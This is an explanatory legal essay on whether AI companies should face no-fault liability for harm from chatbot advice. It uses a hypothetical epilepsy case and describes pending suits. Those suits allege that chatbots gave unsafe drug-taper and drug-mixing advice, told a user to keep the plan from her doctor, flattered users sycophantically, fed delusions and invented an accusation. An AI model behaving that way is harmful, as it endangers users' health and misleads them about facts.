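# No-fault liability for AI harm and the risk of weak lawsuits over chatbot advice

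## What no-fault liability means and what is in dispute

No-fault liability requires whoever causes a harm to pay for it, whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. Under most injury law, an injured person recovers money only by proving that someone else was careless. American law has long made exceptions, including for people who blast with dynamite and sellers of defective goods, and a fund financed by the vaccine industry compensates people injured by vaccines. Now that many people ask chatbots medical, legal and financial questions, law professors, policy groups and some state legislators disagree over whether AI companies should also be liable without fault. They disagree about whether having to pay for every harm would lead companies to build safer systems, and whether the courts would fill with weak lawsuits from people who followed a chatbot's advice.

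A hypothetical case shows why the choice of liability rule matters. A man with epilepsy has taken a prescribed anti-seizure drug for years without a seizure. The drug makes him drowsy, so he asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can give it up. The chatbot replies that after so long without a seizure, he can safely stop at once. This is wrong because stopping such a drug abruptly can itself cause seizures. He stops without calling his doctor, has a seizure at the top of a staircase, falls, and is left with a lasting brain injury. Small print under the chat window advises users to check important information.

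One company trained the model and runs the service, so it is both the developer (the company that trains a model) and the deployer (the company that offers it to users). In many products these are separate companies. The man is the user. If he had had the seizure while driving and hit a cyclist, the cyclist would be a third party, someone harmed without having consulted the chatbot. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) mentions a similar real case, in which a Florida pastor is suing because, he says, ChatGPT's bad medical advice led to a blockage in his lung.

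Under negligence, the ordinary rule, liability requires proof that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists the elements the user would have to prove: the company owed him a duty of care, it breached that duty, he suffered an injury the law recognises, and the breach caused the injury. Breach is the hardest to prove because he needs evidence of something the company should have done but didn't, perhaps testing how the model handles questions about stopping medicines, and most of that evidence is in the company's own files. A judge decides whether the duty exists, and the jury usually decides the rest, including the amount of damages. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas explains in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that the factors relevant to breach include how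 foreseeable and grave the risk was and how burdensome the safeguards would have been.

Under strict liability, a court can hold someone liable for harm they caused without proof that they were careless. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives an example in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*. If a neighbour's dog gets through the fence and damages a car, the neighbour pays, however good the fence was. The law professor Gabriel Weil uses dynamite and pet tigers as examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*. Courts apply strict liability to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, meaning uncommon activities that create large risks even when done carefully. If the law put chatbots in that class, the user would have to prove only that the answer caused his injury and what the injury cost him. If he relied instead on product liability, which makes manufacturers and sellers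 liable for injuries from defective products, he would also have to prove a defect. In either case, a jury would still decide, under a judge's instructions.

A no-fault compensation fund pays injured people by a set schedule without proof of fault, usually in place of a lawsuit. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, writes that such a fund need only verify that harm occurred and that it falls within a covered category. An injured chatbot user would submit his chat record, prescription and hospital notes, and an administrator would decide the claim. The best-known American model is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which by Haykel's account has paid out over $4 billion since the 1980s. Special masters, who are judicial officers sitting without a jury, decide its claims. For many injuries they use a table, and they presume that a listed vaccine caused a listed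 injury if the injury followed within a set time. Sie, in *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation*, proposes a similar fund for patients injured by medical AI. Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a state-backed fund aimed at harm from products that companies test under a regulator's supervision.

People use "no-fault" for both strict liability and funds, which causes much confusion. The fear that jurors will side with an injured individual against a large company applies to strict liability, where jurors hear the case and set the award. It applies much less to a fund, where no jury decides the claim, but some schemes are mixed. Haykel reports that twelve states run no-fault car insurance, and such systems still let people sue for severe injuries above a threshold. A lasting brain injury is the kind of harm that would cross such a threshold,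 and a jury would then hear the user's case.

### What an injured person must still prove

A person suing under no-fault liability must still prove causation and damage. In the medication case, the user must prove two causal links, and the company could dispute both. The first is that he stopped the drug because of the chatbot's answer, but he was already tired of the side effects and might have stopped anyway. The second is that stopping caused the seizure, but seizures can return even in people who take every pill. A writer on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog mostly by law professors, expected people who sue over a program's output to struggle to prove causation and damages even after proving fault. The writer thought a prominent disclaimer might make judges and some juries even more sceptical.

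Product liability also requires a defect. Open Casebook, a library of law-school texts, gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, worked properly. The carmaker owed the shop's owners nothing, even though its car had hurt them. The standard definitions of a defect come from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose "restatements" guide courts without binding them. In 1965 the institute endorsed a rule that held sellers liable for unreasonably dangerous defects even if they had taken all possible care, and most states then adopted it. The institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* replaced that rule in the late 1990s with three categories of defect, and CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a teaching text, sets out the wording.

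A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. For a chatbot, that might be a corrupted copy of the model on one group of servers. A design defect is a flaw in the plan, so it is present in every unit. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this weighing of risk against cost the risk-utility test. As an alternative, the user might point to a version of the model that declines to approve stopping a prescription and sends people to a pharmacist. A warning defect is a failure to give reasonable instructions or warnings. Here he would argue that the answer itself needed a caution, even with small print under the chat window.

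Liability is fully strict only for manufacturing defects. When a plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, the jury is again judging the company's choices. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball describes the 1998 change as a move toward something more like negligence. A bill that makes developers strictly liable for *harm* therefore removes the largest obstacle a plaintiff faces, but one that makes them strictly liable for *defects* may change much less than its label suggests.

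Small differences in wording can decide cases. In *Ford v. Ledesma*, which CALI reprints, a truck's rear axle assembly broke and the owner blamed a manufacturing defect. Ford said it broke when he hit two parked cars. The jury voted eleven to one for the owner and awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the jury instructions had left out the requirement that the truck depart from its specifications. Without that requirement, jurors could have held Ford liable for the truck's design, and Texas law requires proof of a safer alternative for a design claim.

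The last issue is the user's own conduct, since jurors may well blame him for taking a chatbot's word over his doctor's. Comparative fault reduces damages by the share of the harm the injured person caused. By Haykel's count, 12 states apply it in pure form, so even a plaintiff who bears most of the blame recovers something. Another 33 bar recovery once the plaintiff's share of the fault reaches a cut-off, which is 50 percent in ten of them and 51 percent in the other 23. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia keep an older rule under which any fault defeats the claim. South Dakota has its own rule. If jurors blamed the user and the company equally, he would recover half his losses in 35 states and nothing in 14 others. These rules apply to negligence claims, but most states also let a maker raise the injured person's fault, in some form, against a strict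 product-liability claim. If a new statute doesn't address whether the user's fault counts, the courts will have to decide.

### How a claim moves through an American court

Tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it, so the user's prospects depend heavily on where he sues. The Constitution guarantees a jury in most federal suits for damages, and nearly every state has a similar guarantee. But judges decide which cases reach a jury. A judge can dismiss a complaint at the start if the law would give no remedy even if every fact in it were true. Later, once the parties have exchanged evidence, the judge can end the case if no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. Federal judges must also examine an expert's qualifications and methods before the expert may testify, a duty that the Congressional Research Service traces to a 1993 Supreme Court decision, *Daubert*. The user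 relies on a neurologist to prove causation, so he could lose the case if the judge excludes that testimony.

If the plaintiff wins, the jury can award medical costs, lost earnings, and a sum for pain and suffering, which has no market price. If the defendant's conduct was egregious, the jury can also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation and are meant to punish or deter. Many states cap punitive damages.

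Few people with a brain injury can pay a lawyer by the hour for several years, so the user would agree to a contingency fee. The lawyer would take a share of any money recovered, often about a third, and nothing if the user loses. The lawyer usually advances the cost of experts too. Lawyers are therefore selective, and they consider the size of the likely award as much as the strength of the case. Someone with a plausible story and a catastrophic injury will find a lawyer, but someone with the same story and a week of dizziness probably will not, because a third of a small award does not cover the work.

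Each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, with narrow exceptions. For example, a court can order a party that acts in bad faith or vexatiously to pay the other side's fees (New York City Bar Association, 2023). A company that defeats an honest but mistaken claim still pays for its whole defence. Partly for that reason, most suits that survive the early motions settle for an amount that reflects what each side thinks a jury would do.

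### Frivolous, opportunistic and merely unsuccessful

Critics of wider liability often warn of frivolous suits, but "frivolous" has a narrower meaning in law than in conversation. In *Neitzke v. Williams* (1989), a prisoner's suit over medical care, the U.S. Supreme Court defined a frivolous complaint as one without an arguable basis in law or in fact. Prison officials had urged the justices to treat every complaint that fails to state a valid legal claim as frivolous, to halt what they called a flood of suits. The justices unanimously refused, because a claim can raise a close question and still lose. They also reasoned that the cost of suing and the fear of sanctions deter paying litigants from filing most baseless suits, but much less often deter them from filing arguable suits that end up losing.

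The sanctions come from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database). Under this rule, whoever files a suit certifies that its legal claims rest on existing law or a nonfrivolous argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence or probably will after investigation. A lawyer does not break the rule merely by being the first to ask a court to extend product liability to chatbots.

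A nuisance-value suit is a weak suit that someone brings because the defendant will pay something to avoid the cost of defending it. If a company cannot recover what it would spend to get a case dismissed, settling for less than that amount saves it money, even when it is sure to win. But a company that expects many such suits has a reason to fight the early ones, since paying invites more.

Small changes to the facts could make the medication case any of these. If the man never used the chatbot and invented the conversation, his suit is frivolous. If he had stopped the drug a month before he asked, and his lawyer knows this but sues in the hope of a quick settlement, it is a nuisance-value suit. If everything happened as he says, but the jury believes the company's neurologist that the seizure would have happened anyway, he brought an honest claim and lost. Filters that work against the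 invented claim, such as sanctions, would not and should not stop the honest one.

Changing the liability rule also changes which claims count as weak. A user who can prove everything except carelessness has a poor case under negligence but a good one under strict liability for harm. A company that calls such a suit meritless under strict liability is objecting to the rule itself. Anyone forecasting how many bad claims no-fault liability would bring therefore has to state which rule they are using to judge those claims.

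### The two positions

Supporters hold that developers should pay because they can do the most to prevent the harm. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that a company bearing the full cost of its harms will invest in precautions for as long as they save more than they cost. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that victims cannot prove fault because design and safety choices are hidden inside a few laboratories. Many tort scholars share that concern about proof, according to an article summary in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, though another article there gives a qualified defence of negligence as the main basis for liability.

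Some of this advocacy concerns harms very different from the one in the medication case. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would impose strict liability, with no proof of defect, only for disasters that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. One man's fall is far below these thresholds, but the bill counts harm over any twelve-month period as well as per event, so a court might have to decide whether a year of similar injuries can be added together. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped to design covers only people who were not users. Weil accepts that users, unlike third parties, can put some pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere.

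Critics argue that such a rule would burden useful products, and that lawsuits are a poor way to find out which products are unsafe. Eugene Volokh, a legal scholar, described the worry about juries in The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, though he was discussing defamation and negligent design, which still require fault. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which generally argues for business in court, says that sympathetic plaintiffs' claims are hard to dismiss on legal grounds and that fighting each case on its facts is far more expensive. Tone, who writes for the free-speech group FIRE, expects developers to respond by restricting answers on the practical subjects people find most useful. Frazier doubts that judges and state officials have the expertise. Ball prefers negotiated contracts or safe harbours, which protect companies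 that meet stated safety requirements.

The quarrel is older than AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* recounts how strict liability made it much easier to recover for defective products from the 1960s, and how many states began to enact limits in the 1980s. For chatbots, Sarel, in *Restraining ChatGPT*, reduces the matter to whether the law needs to intervene at all, whether regulation or liability should do the work, and, if liability, whether it should be strict. A legislator with a bill to write has to be more specific:

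- whether present law already reaches cases like the medication case, and how reliably
- whether to choose strict liability, a fund, or a fund with lawsuits kept for the worst injuries
- whether the developer pays, or the deployer, or both
- whether users may claim or only third parties
- which harms count, and whether the claimant must show a defect
- how far a user's own carelessness reduces the award
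- which limits on weak claims to adopt, and how many sound claims they would shut out along the way

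## How a claim over chatbot advice runs under present law

It is too early to judge from results whether present law covers the medication case. A search of court dockets up to 25 October 2026 found no ruling that held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. Judges have decided early motions, companies have settled, and many more suits are pending. The user's lawyer would have to argue from older cases about books, charts and newspapers, and from a few recent chatbot decisions by trial judges and a small-claims tribunal, which do not bind other courts.

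The user would probably make the same claims as other plaintiffs. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their sixteen-year-old son Adam killed himself following long conversations with ChatGPT. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges a design defect and a failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The strict liability claims require an injury caused by a product, so the user would first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product.

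### Whether advice is a product

In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, fell critically ill, and needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher for product liability and negligence, and a federal appeals court ruled against them on both claims. The judges reasoned that product liability law was developed for tangible things, which include a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. They also worried that liability without fault for ideas might deter people from publishing useful ones. The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of the books it sells.

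The plaintiffs had relied on a line of cases about aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the same court had accepted that a chart of the approach to Las Vegas was a defective product because it drew the views from above and from the side to different scales. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), it upheld strict liability against the chartmaker even though the faulty landing procedure came from the federal government. The *Winter* judges did not overrule those cases but read them narrowly, comparing a chart to a compass and the mushroom guide to a book on how to use a compass. They also remarked that software might count as a product when it fails to produce the result its makers designed it for.

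The EU's Court of Justice drew a similar distinction in *KRONE* (C-65/20, 2021). An Austrian newspaper had printed a health tip that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A subscriber left it on for about three hours and had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the bad advice was a service and was unrelated to the paper as a physical object. The EU has since adopted a directive that extends product liability to software.

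The chatbot's answer about the anti-seizure drug partly resembles both the guide and the charts. Like the guide, it is prose that did harm only because someone believed it. But software composed it on demand for one man's stated circumstances, and he used it to decide what to do next, as a pilot uses a chart. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas the company in the medication case built the system that produced the answer. A judge could reasonably follow *Winter* or distinguish it.

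The best-known ruling on a chatbot is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, alleged that the companion app Character.AI was responsible for the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Orlando, refused to dismiss her main claims. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from defects in the app, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service, but according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the judge disagreed because Garcia's allegations focused on specific design features. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that the judge also let a product claim proceed against Google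 as the maker of a component. A developer whose model runs inside another company's chatbot could face the same claim.

The user has a harder case than Garcia under this distinction. His natural complaint is that the chatbot told him something false, and that is an idea expressed within the app. His lawyer must instead describe the same event as a design flaw. He might allege that the company released a system with no check for questions about stopping a prescription, or trained it to agree too readily with what users seem to want. The families suing OpenAI in California have taken this approach. In the petition filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), they list as defects ChatGPT's lasting memory of personal details, its human-like mannerisms and its heightened sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). Those features explain how a lonely person might come to depend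 on a chatbot much better than they explain why it got a fact about a drug wrong. If a lawyer can turn every wrong answer into a missing safeguard, the judge's distinction will not keep many claims out.

*Garcia* is also weaker authority than its fame suggests. Judge Conway ruled only on a motion to dismiss. In July 2025 she declined to allow an early appeal on the question, and the parties settled before a higher court could review her reasoning. Judges in the social media cases have split on the same issue. In 2023 a California judge called Facebook more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state declined to classify whole platforms and examined each disputed feature separately. Ayanian writes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the California decision cited for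 this concerned sales tax on programs delivered on punch cards. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court papers.

If the judge accepts that the chatbot is a product, the user still has to prove the defect. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that nobody knows precisely why a generative model chooses some words over others. With an ordinary program, an expert can point to the faulty line of code and propose a better one. With a language model, the expert is more likely to propose either an addition around the model, such as a filter on certain questions, or different training, whose side effects both sides' experts would dispute.

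California, where most of these suits are pending, makes this step easier than the Restatement does. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. According to Ayanian, the Raines argue their case this way. Alternatively, the plaintiff can show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A no-fault statute would therefore change less in California than in Texas, where the plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative existed.

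### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies have used it to defeat suits over their users' posts, and the National Law Review notes that AI companies may try the same defence. It looks weak in the medication case because no outside person wrote the answer. The company could argue that the model only recombined other people's writing, but the statute counts anyone who helped create or develop the information, even in part, as one of its providers. The defence would be stronger if the chatbot had searched the web and quoted a passage from a health forum word for word.

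The free speech defence is harder to predict. Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive what its chatbots write. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output is protected speech. Another judge may decide differently, and the *Winter* court relied partly on the First Amendment when it refused to make publishers check their books for accuracy.

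Even if the output is speech, the user might still win. A doctor who tells a patient to stop a drug is also speaking, and patients often sue doctors over bad advice. But those suits require proof of fault, which matters under the First Amendment. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a defamation case, the U.S. Supreme Court let states set their own standard of liability when private people sue publishers and broadcasters, as long as they do not impose liability without fault. Courts have not settled whether that limit extends to physical injuries from false medical statements. A company facing strict liability for its chatbot's words would argue that it does, so a no-fault rule may be more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than the negligence rule it replaces.

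### Disclaimers and reasonable reliance

The company in the medication case would also point to the small print that told users to check important information. Two decisions on chatbot errors reached opposite conclusions about whether a person may rely on a chatbot's answer, and neither involved a physical injury.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards, but linked to another page of the site that gave the opposite rule. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. It saw no reason why a customer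 should know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The tribunal awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and ChatGPT invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. The journalist had seen general warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and ChatGPT had replied in the same conversation that it could not open the document. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the summary as fact. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless, and Walters had suffered no loss because the journalist soon realised the accusation was false and never published it.

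Like the airline customer, the man with epilepsy believed what he read and acted on it. But he was using a general-purpose chatbot under a standing warning, and he was asking about medicine rather than the company's own prices. His best argument against the warning is that a generic caution is hard to reconcile with an answer that told him, without qualification, that he could safely stop at once. Product liability law also helps him somewhat, because under the Restatement a seller of a new product cannot use a disclaimer to bar a claim for injury to a person. The warning is still evidence, though, and jurors may reduce his award if they decide that a sensible person would have heeded it.

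*Walters* also contains the clearest judicial statement so far on negligence and chatbot errors. Walters had argued that it was careless to release a system that makes up false statements about people. The judge answered that, on this reasoning, any developer that ran a chatbot would face liability for the chatbot's mistakes, however much care the developer took. On the judge's view, a model's error does not by itself prove negligence.

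### Causation and the user's own fault

OpenAI's response to the Raines shows how a company contests causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT caused it. OpenAI told the court that the chatbot had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times. It also cited messages in which he said he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the product. The company blamed his misuse of ChatGPT as well, and pointed to terms that forbid people under 18 from using it without a parent's consent.

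California asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It need not be the only factor, but in cases about medical care the plaintiff must show through expert testimony that the harm probably would not have happened without the conduct. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts of each case. The user in the medication case has one advantage over the suicide plaintiffs. Courts have often treated suicide as a deliberate act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. The medication user never meant to hurt himself, so the company could not make that argument.

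The chat log can help either side. Most injury cases have no record of what the injured person was thinking, but here the jury could read what he asked, what he disclosed, and what he planned to do before he saw the answer. If he asked once and stopped the drug that evening, the log is close to proof that the answer led him to stop. If he asked six times, was told five times to see his doctor, and acted on the sixth reply, the company will show the jury all six replies to argue that he ignored its warnings.

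The jury will also consider the same log when judging his own fault. California applies pure comparative fault, and since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978) its courts have applied it to strict product liability as well as negligence. A California jury that put most of the blame on him would therefore reduce his award but not defeat his claim.

### The suits over medical and legal advice

On 27 October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old woman with epilepsy, brought a suit against OpenAI that closely resembles the medication case. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) sets out their allegations, which no court has yet tested. Wan was taking 400 milligrams of the anti-seizure drug lamotrigine a day. She worried that it affected her speech, and she had job interviews ahead because Amazon was eliminating her role. Her parents allege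 that on 16 January GPT-4o, an older model then available in ChatGPT, gave her a plan to reduce the dose to zero over about 25 days. They also allege that ChatGPT advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her after she declined a blood test for her drug level. She died on or about 12 February. Her parents say the medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and that her blood contained 0.64 micrograms of the drug per millilitre, against a laboratory range of 3 to 14.

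Both sides can argue from the pace of the taper. The Food and Drug Administration's label for the drug recommends reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, by about half each week, so the 25-day plan was longer than that minimum. Yet doctors considered the plan unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). The label covers how a doctor should withdraw the drug, but not whether this patient should have stopped taking it. The blood level supports the claim that she had nearly stopped. But sudden death in epilepsy also occurs in people who take every dose, so her parents will need experts to show that the taper probably caused her death.

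The allegation about hiding the plan from her doctor may matter more than the schedule. A company can hardly rely on its warning to check important information if its chatbot advised the user against the obvious way of checking. To show that a better design was possible, her parents argue that OpenAI set a hard limit for copyright but let users override its medical guidance, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports. If they can prove that, they need not speculate about what was feasible, because the company had already built such a limit for another subject. An OpenAI spokesman called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that was no longer available. OpenAI says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, a day after the estimated date of her death.

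Scott Winters, the Florida pastor with the lung blockage mentioned earlier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in July 2026 (The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026) gives his age as 55). Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to put off medical care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Causation works differently in his case because the chatbot did not cause the clot, so he has to show what harm earlier treatment would have prevented.

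In a suit from May 2026, the parents of Samuel Nelson, a college student, allege that he died of an accidental overdose after following ChatGPT's advice on mixing drugs. They say that on the day of the overdose it "actively recommended" combining Xanax, a sedative, with kratom, a plant-based drug, and suggested he could add Benadryl, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from the family's lawyers, describes the chatbot encouraging increasingly dangerous behaviour over several months. OpenAI will probably argue that an adult who mixes recreational drugs bears much of the blame, and a jury may accept that argument more readily than it would if he had been taking a prescribed medicine.

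Chatbot advice can also harm third parties. In March 2026 the American arm of the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman who had settled a disability claim to drop her lawyer and try to reopen the case, and then helped her produce many baseless filings that the insurer had to answer. The insurer's loss is purely financial. Product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself, so a no-fault rule based on it would probably leave out most bad legal, tax and investment advice.

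Several of these plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practising a profession without a licence. Nippon Life says it practised law, while Wan's parents (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*) and Winters (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*) say it practised medicine. The accusation appeals to plaintiffs because a licensing law might supply a ready-made standard of care. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that a chiropractor's lack of a medical licence did not itself show that he had treated a patient carelessly, although the state's legislature later made it evidence of negligence.

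### The wider docket

Most of the pending injury suits concern suicide, delusion or violence, and the largest group is in California. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, JCCP 5431. Coordination puts the evidence-gathering and the common legal questions before one judge. OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of a woman whose son killed her, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. The order also paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over, which delayed any ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. That ruling will also carry weight in the medical-advice suits, which are in the same state's courts.

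Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026. Four are injury suits, filed in San Francisco by Tech Justice Law and its partners, who expect them to be added to the coordinated group. Another is a proposed class action over children's data.

The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the other eight, and Florida had brought a similar suit in June. They mainly allege that OpenAI promised safety its products did not deliver, and their examples include dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Because the states are suing mainly over what the company told the public, their cases depend much less on proving what caused one person's injury. These cases could lead to penalties and court orders without settling whether an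 injured user can recover damages.

Third parties have the added difficulty of showing that the chatbot's maker owed them a duty. A woman suing over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A cyclist hit by the driver who had stopped his epilepsy drug would have an easier argument, because a seizure at the wheel is a foreseeable result of bad advice about seizures and involves no crime.

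Character Technologies, the company in *Garcia*, has gone furthest through the process. Early in 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). On 12 October it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or looks for a buyer. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. When it filed, it had $50 million to $100 million in assets and more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

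Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's own explanation for its bankruptcy. It told the court that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," had left it short of cash, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360 emphasizes the cost of development. While the company was defending ordinary negligence and product claims, and before any court had found it liable, it added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources and stopped people under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. Bankruptcy normally halts pending suits and leaves the people who brought them to share what remains with other creditors.

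### Which hurdles a no-fault rule would remove

Under strict liability for harm, the user would not have to prove carelessness. If the statute also expressly covered chatbot output and did not require a defect, he would not have to argue over whether the output is a product or a service, or identify a better design. A rule limited to defective products would leave him with both problems.

A state legislature cannot remove the federal defences. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, whatever standard of fault they use, and the First Amendment objection may grow stronger if a state imposes liability without fault. Under a no-fault statute, the user would still have to prove causation and damage, and his own fault could reduce his award unless the statute ruled that out. Under any liability rule, he could collect no more than the company is able to pay.

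In *Walters*, a no-fault rule would have removed one of OpenAI's grounds for winning, but OpenAI would still have won because Walters had suffered no loss and the only reader of the false story did not believe it. In *Raine*, OpenAI's central defence is that ChatGPT did not cause the death, and OpenAI could also argue this under strict liability.

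## Checking whether no-fault liability would buy more safeguards

Removing the need to prove carelessness would help the man with epilepsy get paid, but it might not have made the chatbot less likely to give him the wrong answer. In the standard economic analysis, a company takes the same precautions under negligence as under strict liability if courts judge care perfectly. The incentive case for strict liability therefore depends on the things courts judge badly or never examine.

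### Care and activity level

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compared the two rules by the incentives they create. He deliberately left out court costs, risk-spreading, and fairness. His later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2005), gives the simplest version of the argument. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the resulting chance of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident causes. The total cost to society is *x + p(x)h*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum.

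Under strict liability, the company pays for both the care and the harm. It therefore chooses the level of care that minimizes their combined cost, which is the best level, without a court having to say what that is. Under negligence, the company also chooses the best level if the court sets the standard of reasonable care at exactly that level. If it spends less, it has to pay for the harm, and if it spends more, it gains nothing because it already escapes liability. But the court needs far more information under negligence, because it must work out what the company should have done and then find out what it did.

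The rules lead to different activity levels, meaning how much of a risky activity people do rather than how carefully they do it. In Shavell's driving example, careful drivers under negligence owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they consider only their own enjoyment and will take a trip on a whim. Under strict liability, they also consider the expected harm to pedestrians from each trip. Strict liability reduces business activity by raising prices. Taxi companies, for example, would charge higher fares, so people would take fewer rides. A company under negligence expands until one more unit of activity is worth *x*, while a strictly liable company expands only until it is worth *x + p(x)h*.

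Courts could in theory make activity level part of reasonable care, but they would have to decide, for example, how many miles a person ought to drive. In the medication case, a court would have to decide how many medical questions a chatbot ought to answer.

The user can also take care, most obviously by phoning his doctor, but he has no financial reason to do so if he will recover his full loss regardless. Shavell's remedy is a defence of contributory negligence, which denies compensation to a victim who took less than reasonable care. With that defence, both sides again take proper care under either rule. However, Shavell proved that no rule based only on the losses and each side's level of care can get both sides' activity levels right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss. Legislators therefore have to decide whose activity it matters more to restrain.

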